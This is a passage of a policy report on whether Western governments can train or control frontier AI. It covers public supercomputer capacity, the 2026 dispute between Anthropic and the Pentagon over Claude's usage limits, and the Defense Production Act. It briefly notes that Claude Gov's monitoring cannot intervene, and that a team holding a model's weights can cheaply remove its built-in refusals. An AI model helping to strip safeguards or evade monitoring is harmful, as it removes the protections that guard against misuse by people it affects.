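The chip's speed needs checking because manufacturers quote several speeds for the same product. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Supercomputing Resources* lists a speed of 72 × 10^15 for a server with eight Blackwell chips, or 9 × 10^15 per chip. That speed is for 8-bit numbers, which are quick to multiply but not very precise, and it almost certainly assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros. Ordinary training usually cannot use sparsity, so the usable speed is half as high. Using 16-bit numbers, the more cautious choice for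 training, halves it again, to 2.25 × 10^15. A team that managed to do the whole run in 8-bit arithmetic could finish in about 64 days.

HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* reports a headline speed of 2,200 exaflops for Solstice and Equinox together, or 20 × 10^15 operations per second per chip, almost nine times the figure used here. That speed must be for even lower-precision arithmetic, which suits running a finished model better than training one.

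Colossus 2, xAI's second data center in Memphis, is one of the largest private sites with a published chip count. Elon Musk announced in July 2025 that its first batch would be 550,000 Blackwell chips. Larger sites may have opened since. The table uses the same formula, with 16-bit speeds and 40 percent utilisation throughout.

| Machine | Chips | Peak speed per chip (FLOP per second) | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
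|---|---|---|---|
| Lux (running) | 4,000 | 2.5 × 10^15 | 7.9 years |
| Equinox (planned) | 10,000 | 2.25 × 10^15 | 3.5 years |
| El Capitan (running) | Equal to 44,000 H100s | 10^15 | 1.8 years |
| Solstice (planned) | 100,000 | 2.25 × 10^15 | 129 days |
| Colossus, as of March 2025 | 200,000 | 10^15 | 145 days |
| Colossus 2, first batch | 550,000 | 2.25 × 10^15 | 23 days |

Solstice would be only slightly faster than the machine xAI already had in early 2025, but it would cut the government's time for such a run from nearly two years on El Capitan to about four months. The run would be even shorter if Solstice gets Vera Rubin chips.

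On paper, the government already has enough chips for a smaller run. At 40 percent utilisation, El Capitan could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 66 days, matching the scale of some of 2025's largest training runs. But the government would have to suspend the machine's main work, simulating nuclear weapons, for two months, and engineers would have to reach that utilisation on a computer designed mainly for simulation.

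### What the sum leaves out

The formula leaves out the experiments needed to work out what to run. If the final run takes 10 to 23 percent of research computing, as it did at the companies Denain and Wu studied, the experiments and the final run together would occupy Solstice for one and a half to three and a half years. By then the private labs would probably have moved on to larger runs.

It also assumes that nobody else needs the machine. The Genesis Mission has 297 projects with a claim on its computers, and under a Lux-style arrangement half the time would go to paying users, which would double the wait. A government that really wanted a frontier model could remove the other users, but if companies had paid for most of Solstice, their contracts might forbid it.

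Staffing is probably the harder problem. The national laboratories employ excellent computer scientists and have run very large machines for decades, but far fewer of those scientists have pre-trained and post-trained a general model at frontier scale. The order sets up fellowships, internships and apprenticeships for scientists who use AI, but no team to build a general model. The government could try to hire a team from AI companies, or pay one of the companies to do the work. Under a contract, it could direct the training run and keep the weights, but it might have to go back to the same company for the next model.

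The order calls the federal scientific datasets the largest such collection in the world, and no private lab can match the secret parts. But Gil told Wilkinson that making the datasets ready for AI still requires "a huge amount of effort". Training a general model also requires large amounts of ordinary text and code, and the human judgments and practice tasks used in post-training. Genesis isn't collecting any of these on a frontier scale.

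### Europe and Britain

The European Union has a more explicit plan for public frontier computing. In 2025 the European Commission proposed up to five "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, to train very large models, and set a target of €20 billion in investment. By June 2025 it had received 76 expressions of interest. If built with Blackwell chips, each site would match Solstice. The gigafactories are still only planned, and companies would put up much of the money, so who would control the computing time is an open question here too.

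The EU's actual purchase is smaller. Rißka reports in *LUMI AI Factory* that the next public AI machine, LUMI-AI in Finland, will cost €387.8 million and start operating in 2027. Kelly (2026) reports in *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract* that the contract went to Bull, a computer maker that the French government has taken back into public ownership. The machine will therefore be publicly owned and made by a state-owned company, but its chips will come from AMD, so the supply still depends on an American company and on American export policy.

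Britain's main public AI machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips. At about 10^15 FLOP per second each, they would take roughly 15 years to complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP. The British government plans to expand public AI computing twentyfold by 2030. Even a machine 20 times the size of Isambard-AI would take about nine months to complete the same run.

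Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025. It may be the closest that a Western public body has come to making a general model itself. Apertus has 70 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Multiplying those two numbers together and then by six, a common rule of thumb for training compute, gives about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a sixteenth of 10^26. The Swiss team had the skills, data and machine for a complete training run and published the results openly, which few companies do, but the run was well below the frontier.

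### The readings in December 2026

The United States scores 1 for *state-directed training runs*. The Energy Department has announced that researchers will train "frontier models" on the Argonne machines, but there is no public sign that it is directing a frontier-scale run or has a budget or team for one. The EU and Britain score 0. The EU's gigafactories would supply computing but leave the choice of models largely to their users. No Western government is known to have trained a frontier model.

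For *state-held data centers*, the United States scores 5 on ownership alone, because the government owns El Capitan and other large machines. Those machines could handle a 2025-sized training run if they were used for nothing else. Britain also scores 5 on ownership because it has public AI machines, though at a much smaller scale. The United States and the EU each score only 1 for owning a machine that could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP within a few months. Solstice would raise that American score to 5 only if the government, and not Oracle or Nvidia, ends up owning it.

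## Military contracts with frontier labs and the dispute with Anthropic

The American military and intelligence services get their frontier models from private labs under contract. Anthropic began providing Claude to them in November 2024, according to DW's *Anthropic* (2026). In early 2026 the company and the Pentagon disagreed over what the military may do with Claude, and the lawsuits that followed revealed unusually detailed information about what a government receives when it buys frontier AI.

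### What the agencies bought

Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of the lawsuits, set out the undisputed facts in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security customers, through partner companies' platforms.

The commercial Claude has three kinds of protection. Anthropic trains the model to follow human intentions, runs software that looks for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and requires customers to agree to a usage policy. Claude Gov's monitoring software is much weaker. It gives prompts a risk score but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy for the military was also looser than the commercial one, and by January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.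 It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that fire without human involvement.

Anthropic has no technical way to enforce those two limits. After delivering the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, Anthropic cannot read the military's prompts, alter the model or switch it off. The model doesn't change by itself either, so if the Pentagon wants a better one, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies test before anyone uses it in operations.

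This gives the government more than an ordinary subscription would. A business that uses Claude over the internet loses access if Anthropic closes its account, but the military's copy would keep working. It is less clear who physically holds the weights. If they are stored in a partner's cloud, officials may be able to run the model but not be free to move or modify it.

The contracts are small by the industry's standards. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and it made awards with the same ceiling to Google, OpenAI and xAI that summer. Anthropic's award averages at most $100 million a year, less than 1 percent of the company's revenue, which was running at about $14 billion a year in early 2026 according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Is Trying To Make an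 Example* (2026). The Pentagon was paying for help adapting finished models to military work, and even the full $200 million would probably not cover the cost of one leading model.

In late February 2026, Claude was the only model in the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*. xAI had just signed a contract to bring its model, Grok, into classified settings. The Pentagon already used OpenAI's and Google's models for unclassified work and was speeding up talks about using them for classified work too.

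| Arrangement | What the government received |
|---|---|
| Claude, from November 2024 | Use of a company's model |
| Claude Gov, from March 2025 | Use of a custom model that Anthropic trained but could not see or change once the military had it |
| Awards of summer 2025 | Help in applying models to military work, up to $200 million per lab |
| Anthropic's agreement with the federal purchasing agency, August 2025 | An offer of Claude Gov to all three branches of government |
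| xAI's contract, by February 2026 | Use of Grok in classified settings |
| OpenAI's deal, late February 2026 | Use of OpenAI's models, reportedly with an agreed "safety layer" |

The contracts are not public, so one of them may include a right to retrain a model. In Lin's account of Claude Gov, Anthropic trains every new version, and the Pentagon tests it and decides whether to install it, which is evidence against such a right.

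### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. From early December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the Pentagon's research and engineering.

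On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, made the demand a general policy by instructing the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract to buy AI services. Until then Anthropic could have hoped for an exception and other labs could have negotiated their own limits, but now any lab that wanted military work had to expect the same demand.

The dispute worsened over a raid in Venezuela on 3 January, when American forces captured the country's president, Nicolás Maduro. They used Claude in the operation through Palantir, a software company that works with the military. Michael later complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned this use in a conversation with a contractor. Amodei told Hegseth that Anthropic had not raised any such concern with Palantir. According to Judge Lin, it is undisputed that he also told the Pentagon Anthropic had no objection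 to the use of Claude in that situation. It remains unclear what the executive said.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's worries understandable, and said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the military's business partners, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) also reported both threats that day.

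The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, objected that Claude could not be both a danger to the military and essential to it. That is not quite right, because a country can depend on a supplier it distrusts, as some buyers of Russian gas have. But the two remedies do conflict, since one would remove Claude from the military's systems and the other would keep it there by force.

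Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies that already relied on it, such as the Pentagon, had six months to stop. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with it. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

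Michael's four-page justification is dated 2 March, one business day after the announcement, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying he thought they were "very close". Anthropic received notice of its designation the same day. That week, the Pentagon's chief information officer told Pentagon components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

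Less is public about OpenAI's agreement than about Anthropic's. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the safety layer that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater". He runs OpenAI's closest rival and had just lost the Pentagon as a customer, so his description should be discounted somewhat. If the layer does restrict what the military can do, the Pentagon gave OpenAI something similar in kind to what it had refused Anthropic; otherwise, OpenAI accepted the terms that Anthropic had turned down.

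### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon bases its case on accountability. It argues that elected leaders, Congress and the courts decide what the military may do, and that a supplier that adds its own limits puts a private company's judgement above theirs. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, the department's position is that it must decide for itself what its AI tools can safely do. Thayer (2026), writing on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, makes a practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a military that depends on a tool cannot plan properly if the vendor keeps control over lawful uses of it.

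Michael gave the example of a meeting on 4 December at which, by his account, Anthropic said the military would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic was offering some flexibility, but an officer in the middle of an operation could not realistically wait for the company to answer.

The Pentagon denied wanting to do either of the things Anthropic's limits forbid, which is awkward for its side of the dispute. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes its spokesman, Sean Parnell, who said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the limits should not have hindered its work. The best reply is probably that "mass surveillance" has no agreed boundary, so the clause would give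 Anthropic grounds to dispute a program that government lawyers had approved. Even so, the Pentagon had worked under the limits for more than a year without calling them a danger, and had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance during that time.

Anthropic made a different argument for each limit. On autonomous weapons it argued mainly from reliability: Claude makes mistakes, and in this use a mistake can kill the wrong people. Manufacturers in other industries also refuse to approve their products for conditions they were not built for. On surveillance it argued mainly from the law. AI makes it possible to watch Americans in ways that the authors of existing law never considered, so a program might be lawful and still do great harm. (It also worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than the user had intended.)

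The reliability argument should weaken as models improve, while the surveillance argument gets stronger, because a better model can piece together more about more people. But AI companies have less special expertise on surveillance than on reliability, and legislators should decide how much a government may watch its citizens. The Center for American Progress sided with Anthropic but doubted that usage policies could restrain a government, since a lab is unlikely to discover what agencies do on classified systems. It wanted Congress to write the limits into law.

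Both sides agreed that the Pentagon may buy its AI from any supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch to another one. The lawsuits are about whether the Pentagon could also label Anthropic a security risk and exclude it from other companies' military work.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts. The older law, from 2010, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 uses broader language, and challenges under it go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic knows of no earlier public use of the section Hegseth invoked. According to the Center for American Progress, the government had previously treated only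 foreign companies as supply chain risks, including Russia's Kaspersky and China's Huawei.

In California, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. Michael had justified the designation largely on the grounds that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic could do this, and by the summer the government had dropped that argument and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin noted that many software suppliers could attempt the same with their updates, and that nothing suggested Anthropic would try.

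Lin concluded that the administration had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for publicly criticising it, and had denied the company a fair hearing. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal power to bar military contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. Lin blocked his order, stopped agencies from complying with the president's ban, and set aside the designation under the 2010 law.

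The other case went against Anthropic. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. According to Clearinghouse's record of the case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a financial loss to one company against interference with military purchasing during a war. On 25 September a panel upheld the designation by two votes to one, Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

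In the opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas read the 2018 law to cover anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Anthropic had told the court it had no back door or remote switch. Katsas answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon could not use AI systems "trapped in amber", meaning that it would always need newer models whose training Anthropic controlled.

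Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The statute lists "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and she read the whole list as referring to deceptive, hostile acts, whereas Anthropic had announced its limits openly. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The majority said it did not dispute Lin's reading of the 2010 law, which is narrower. But the two courts disagree about why Hegseth acted. Lin thought he was punishing Anthropic's speech, while the D.C. Circuit thought he was responding to the company's refusal to accept a contract term. Michael's memorandum partly supports both views. He wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and rose further when it became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The most likely explanation is that the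 refusal started the dispute and the public quarrel made the penalty harsher, though the D.C. Circuit would not accept the second point.

Neither case is over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The full court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). In the California case, Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). For now, the designation under the 2018 law stands, which keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's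 systems and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon. Lin's ruling prevents agencies from enforcing the president's wider ban.

### Power over one lab, dependence on all of them

The dispute can be read as a display of state power. The federal purchasing agency removed Anthropic's models from its shared AI service on the day of the president's post, and the Treasury, the State Department and others soon cut ties too. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the designation. The company estimated that the measures together would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars of its total revenue in 2026. The Pentagon's contract was worth at most $100 million a year, and most of the Pentagon's leverage came from the many companies that sell to the military and also use Claude.

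That leverage continued after Lin's ruling. After the D.C. Circuit's decision, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor that uses Claude only for its civilian business may well decide that keeping it is not worth the risk.

Even so, the pressure failed in its first aim, which was to make Anthropic accept the clause. Anthropic has since sold its shares to the public. The effect on other labs may be more important. In February, one of Axios's sources saw Google's Gemini as a possible replacement for Claude, provided Google accepted all lawful uses. If the Pentagon's main purpose was to set terms for the whole industry, it could tolerate losing Anthropic.

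There is also good evidence that the Pentagon could not easily do without Anthropic. Before the meeting of 24 February, a defense official told Axios that the Pentagon was still talking to Anthropic only because "we need them and we need them now". One source thought Claude was ahead of its rivals in several areas that mattered to the military, including offensive cyber work. Hegseth called Anthropic a threat to national security but allowed six months to replace it, and Michael was still trying to close a deal after the designation.

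Some of this is weak evidence, because any large organisation needs months to replace software that its staff use every day. That explanation fits the events of April less well. Anthropic was offering a new model, Mythos, to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Senior White House officials met Amodei on 17 April to discuss working together on it. According to press reports that Judge Lin cited, the National Security Agency started using Mythos at around the same time. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, and the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation that same month.

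The two readings can both be true because the government depended on the labs as a group more than on any one of them. Hegseth could break with Anthropic because OpenAI, Google and xAI were all willing to sell or negotiate. All the replacements that Axios's sources discussed came from companies, and the government had no comparable model of its own.

The Pentagon's leverage in this dispute came from competition between its suppliers, which it does not control. That leverage would be much weaker if one lab pulled far ahead of the others, or if several refused the same clause. A joint refusal is possible, since employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities. If it happened, the government would have to drop the clause, compel a company to work for it, or start building a model years behind the labs.

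### What the contracts transfer

One way to judge what a contract has transferred is to ask what the buyer could do if the supplier left. The Pentagon could in principle keep running its last copy of Claude, because Anthropic cannot switch it off. But that copy would soon fall behind newer models, and the Pentagon has no evident way to train a successor. The D.C. Circuit relied on this dependence when it held that Anthropic's influence over future versions was itself a risk.

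Changing a model is much cheaper than building one. A competent team with the weights can remove many of a model's built-in refusals with a modest amount of computing. Yet the senior official who explained the Defense Production Act threat to Axios said the plan was to make Anthropic adapt Claude to the military's needs. Presumably the Pentagon lacked the right to change the model itself, free access to the weights, or people who could do the work. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, cited by the Center for American Progress, distinguished two demands the Pentagon might have made. One was for the existing Claude without the contractual limits, which would have required only new contract wording. The other was for a retrained Claude without its built-in safeguards, which would have kept the Pentagon dependent on Anthropic's engineers.

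The Pentagon gained some skill in testing models. Its staff and the cloud companies test each new model on prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests. A government needs this skill to judge what it is buying, and would need it to build its own model. But testing is a small part of what frontier training requires, and a government can learn it without seeing how a lab made the model.

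On the six-step scale, these contracts put *control of weights* in the United States at 2. A lab agreed to supply a copy of its model that runs where the lab cannot access it, but the copy is frozen and there is no sign that the state owns it. *State-directed training runs* stay at 1 because Anthropic designed and trained Claude Gov itself. Hegseth's January 2026 policy is a standing rule and would score 4 if it were a signpost, but it governs how the military may use the models it buys and binds only labs that want to sell to it. Either reading could rise to 5 only if a contract included the training code and data, a right to retrain, and enough experienced staff to use them.

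## The Defense Production Act and the power to requisition computing

The Defense Production Act, which Pete Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic in February 2026, is the American law that could most directly give the government use of private computing. Congress passed it in September 1950 to supply the Korean War. Title II, one of the original seven titles, let the president requisition property. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending, Congress let that title expire in 1953, along with those on prices and wages, labor disputes and consumer credit. A president can therefore no longer use the act to seize a data center, but he may be able to use it to decide whose work the data center does first.

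### What remains of the act

Title I covers priorities and allocations. Under the priorities power, an agency puts a rating on an order, and the supplier must fill it before any unrated order. The supplier must also pass the rating on to its own suppliers, so a rated order for a supercomputer would also get priority at Nvidia, but the rating would have no force at the factory in Taiwan that makes the chips. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, notes that agencies use this power regularly, including for software and IT services.

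The allocation power goes much further, letting the president decide who gets goods, services or the use of facilities, on whatever conditions he thinks national defense requires. He can also make a company accept a contract it does not want, if it is able to do the work. During the Korean War the government used allocation to divide aluminum and copper between military and civilian factories, and during the Covid pandemic it used Title I to redirect medical supplies. Otherwise it has barely used the allocation power since the 1950s, so nobody knows how broadly the courts would let the president apply it.

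Before using the Defense Production Act to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting that market. AI chips would probably qualify as scarce. The second finding would be harder to justify, because the government could rent chips at the market price. But an order to one company might not count as controlling general distribution, in which case neither finding would be required.

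Title III lets the government lend money, guarantee loans, and buy or promise to buy goods so that companies expand production the military needs. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that purchases and subsidies above $50 million for a single shortage generally need an act of Congress. Congress added $1 billion for the act's use in 2025, and Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports what some of it is for: up to $425 million for upgrading 13 coal-fired power plants, up to $75 million for a coal export terminal, up to $50 million for power transmission in Virginia and West Virginia, and $42 million for a gas pipeline. Some of that electricity may go to data centers, but none of these projects gives the government any chips.

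Title III could still pay for a great deal of computing if Congress wanted it to. The Pentagon has requested about $30.4 billion under the act for 2027, which would buy four machines like xAI's Colossus at the price xAI paid. But the Congressional Research Service highlights chemicals, minerals, missiles and munitions in the request.

Two provisions in Title VII matter most to a company that receives an order under the act. Section 705 lets the president demand reports, records, inspections and sworn testimony, and anyone who wilfully refuses can go to prison for up to a year. Section 707 protects a company from damages if obeying an order makes it break its other contracts, even if a court later finds the order invalid.

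That protection may not require a formal order. In 1976 a federal appeals court applied it to McDonnell Douglas, which had delivered airliners late to Eastern Air Lines after officials informally pressed the industry to put military work first during the Vietnam War. A cloud company that put government work first at an official's informal request might therefore have a defense if its other customers sued. But section 707 does not require the government to reimburse companies. The Supreme Court ruled on this in *Hercules v. United States* (1996), when it rejected a claim by makers of Agent Orange who had settled with veterans.

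Title VII also allows competing companies to make voluntary agreements under government sponsorship, with some protection from antitrust law. This is the provision in the act closest to the joint venture of labs that Aschenbrenner imagined.

### A law that keeps expiring

Most of the act's provisions are temporary, and they lapsed on 30 September 2025 because Congress had not renewed them. In November, Congress revived them until 30 January 2026. In December, it extended them to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

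Section 2004 of a stopgap spending law next extended most of the act from 30 September to 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). The Senate passed the law by 90 votes to 6 on 8 August, the House passed it by 370 to 48 on 1 September, and the president signed it the next day, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. On 5 December, most of the act was six days from expiring.

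A lapse suspends only part of the Act. During the 2025 lapse, agencies could not issue new rated contracts or add ratings to existing ones, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. They could arguably still place rated orders under contracts that already had a rating. Title I and section 705 expire, but the liability protection in section 707 and the provision on voluntary agreements do not.

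A longer renewal, the DPA Modernization Act, would extend the expiring provisions to September 2031. It would also allow the president to use Title I only during a national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. That limit may not restrain him much, because the president declares national emergencies himself. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026, but as of mid-August it had no companion in the Senate.

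### Biden's reporting rule

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the first real use of the act on frontier AI. Section 4.2 of the order relied on the act's Title VII power to collect information. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers had to report their training plans, their protections against theft, who held the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do harm.

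Owners of large computing clusters also had to report. The threshold was a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100 chips. A cluster of that size could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about a month, so the government would learn about very large runs and most of the machines able to do them that quickly.

Such a register would greatly help officials allocate computing, because they can hardly order a company to give up chips they do not know it has. The Commerce Department proposed a regulation in September 2024 that would have required quarterly reports, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The rule would have scored 4 on the six-step scale for a signpost about information, but it would not have given the government any computing to use.

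Rozenshtein recalls that Republicans called even this reporting requirement overreach. They had a serious legal argument. Section 705 lets the government demand information that helps it carry out the act, and it was not obvious which part of the act AI safety tests helped carry out. Trump revoked the order before any court ruled on the question.

### What Hegseth could have ordered

Hegseth's threat went much further than Biden's request for information from companies. Anthropic would not drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon proposed to make it supply Claude on terms it had refused. That would probably have meant using Title I. In Grantham-Philips's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, Joel Dodge, an industrial policy lawyer at Vanderbilt University, said that no government had used the act to dictate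 a company's terms of service or to make it produce something it considered unsafe.

Rozenshtein, who published his analysis the day after the ultimatum, thinks the answer depends on what the government demands. If the Pentagon had only wanted to get ordinary Claude ahead of other customers, its legal position would have been secure. For demands beyond that, he asks whether the act can force a company to make something it does not already make, and whether what the government demands is really new.

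Some agencies have claimed that it can. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whom Rozenshtein cites, thinks Congress would have needed to say so clearly. Commerce Department regulations also favor the narrower reading, since they let a company reject a rated order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform, unless the department directs otherwise. So does the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, which makes judges suspicious when officials claim a vast power based on vague wording. The Court had recently used the doctrine to strike down most of Trump's emergency tariffs.

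Removing the usage limits from the contract is the difficult case. The government could argue that the weights stay the same and only the terms of sale change. Anthropic could answer that it sells nobody a Claude without limits, so the government is asking for a new product. Rozenshtein thinks neither side would win easily, but that the broad wording on allocation, which mentions "conditions", somewhat favors the government. Dodge expected the government to lose. Rozenshtein's more cautious answer seems better supported, because Dodge's point about precedent shows that the demand was unusual but not that it was unlawful.

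Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude without its built-in refusals would be harder to justify, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product, although the act's definition of services includes the development of critical technology. Rozenshtein compares this to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases a judge refused, finding that the government wanted a power Congress had chosen not to give it. The Pentagon's position would have been stronger than the FBI's, because the Defense Production Act expressly allows the government to compel production. Forced retraining could also violate the First Amendment if choosing how a model behaves is a form of expression, which courts have not settled.

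In the table below, the rows on Claude follow Rozenshtein's analysis. His test can also help with computing, so the rows on computing time apply it too.

| Demand | Does the company already sell it? | The government's position |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Claude, ahead of other customers | Yes | Strong |
| Claude without the usage limits | Disputed | Uncertain, perhaps slightly favorable |
| A retrained Claude | Probably not | Weak |
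| Computing time from a cloud company | Yes | Strong |
| Computing time from a company that uses all its chips itself | No | Uncertain |

The government is therefore in a stronger position to demand computing than it was to demand most of what it wanted from Anthropic. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle already rent out chips, so they could fill a government order for chip time without offering a new kind of service.

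Rozenshtein also pointed out that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed Anthropic's behaviour. But Anthropic refused two days after the ultimatum, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk without issuing an order under the act. This is only one test of the threat, though, and Anthropic had unusually firm views on the two limits in dispute.

### An order for a fifth of a cluster

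Suppose a cloud company rents all 500,000 of its Nvidia Blackwell chips to a frontier lab, and the Pentagon wants 100,000 of them to train its own model using 10^27 FLOP. Solstice is planned to have the same number of chips, so on the assumptions used earlier, the run would take about 129 days.

The Commerce Department would issue the order. President Obama's 2012 executive order divides the powers of Title I among several departments, and Commerce covers everything not assigned to another department, as food, energy and health are. The Pentagon would first certify in writing that the program was necessary for national defense. Commerce could then issue a set-aside, which requires a company to reserve capacity for rated orders, and the Pentagon would place its rated order for the chips. Both would go to the cloud company, since the lab only rents its computing.

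The Pentagon might not need the set-aside. If the cloud company sells computing by the hour, a rated order for 100,000 chips could achieve almost the same result under the power that agencies use all the time. A careful government lawyer would probably try that before using the allocation power.

The lab would keep 400,000 chips. A 100-day training run would take 125 days if its engineers could restart from a saved copy on a smaller cluster. More likely, the lab would protect its main run and drop experiments. Measured in H100 equivalents, it would lose about 225,000 chips, or 13 percent of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The order would be expensive and inconvenient, but a leading lab would stay at the frontier. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a literal reading of the act might permit the government to end private frontier training altogether, but that would take orders many times larger,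 covering several companies at once.

The government would still have to pay the regular price, because Commerce's rules only stop a supplier from charging more for a rated order than for a comparable ordinary one. The run would use about 310 million chip-hours. If a chip costs between $3 and $5 an hour (an assumption, because large customers' prices are mostly secret), the run would cost roughly $0.9–1.5 billion. That is two to three times the ceiling that a Senate committee's draft would put on the Genesis Mission's 2027 spending. The money would have to come from the Pentagon's ordinary budget, because Title I carries no funds. If the final run took 10 to 23 percent of research computing, as at the companies Denain and Wu studied, the whole project, including experiments, would cost four to ten times as much as the final run alone.

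The cloud company has few good grounds for refusing. Renting chips is its regular business, and although it could reject a buyer who would not meet its usual terms, Commerce can override that. Refusing would also risk criminal penalties. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Rozenshtein cites, expected Anthropic to respond to an order by complying under protest and immediately asking a court for a temporary restraining order. That approach would also suit a cloud company, which could argue that Commerce was controlling the market for chips without the required findings, or that a general-purpose model was not a defense need.

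A lab that rents its computing would be in a worse position than the cloud company. Section 707 would probably defeat a breach-of-contract claim against the cloud company, so the lab would have to sue the government.

### Compensation and the steel mills

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". Its main effect is to make the government pay for what it requisitions. The Supreme Court said in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019) that courts have no basis for blocking a taking as long as the owner has an adequate way to obtain compensation afterwards. The cloud company would receive the rent in any case, so it might have little left to claim.

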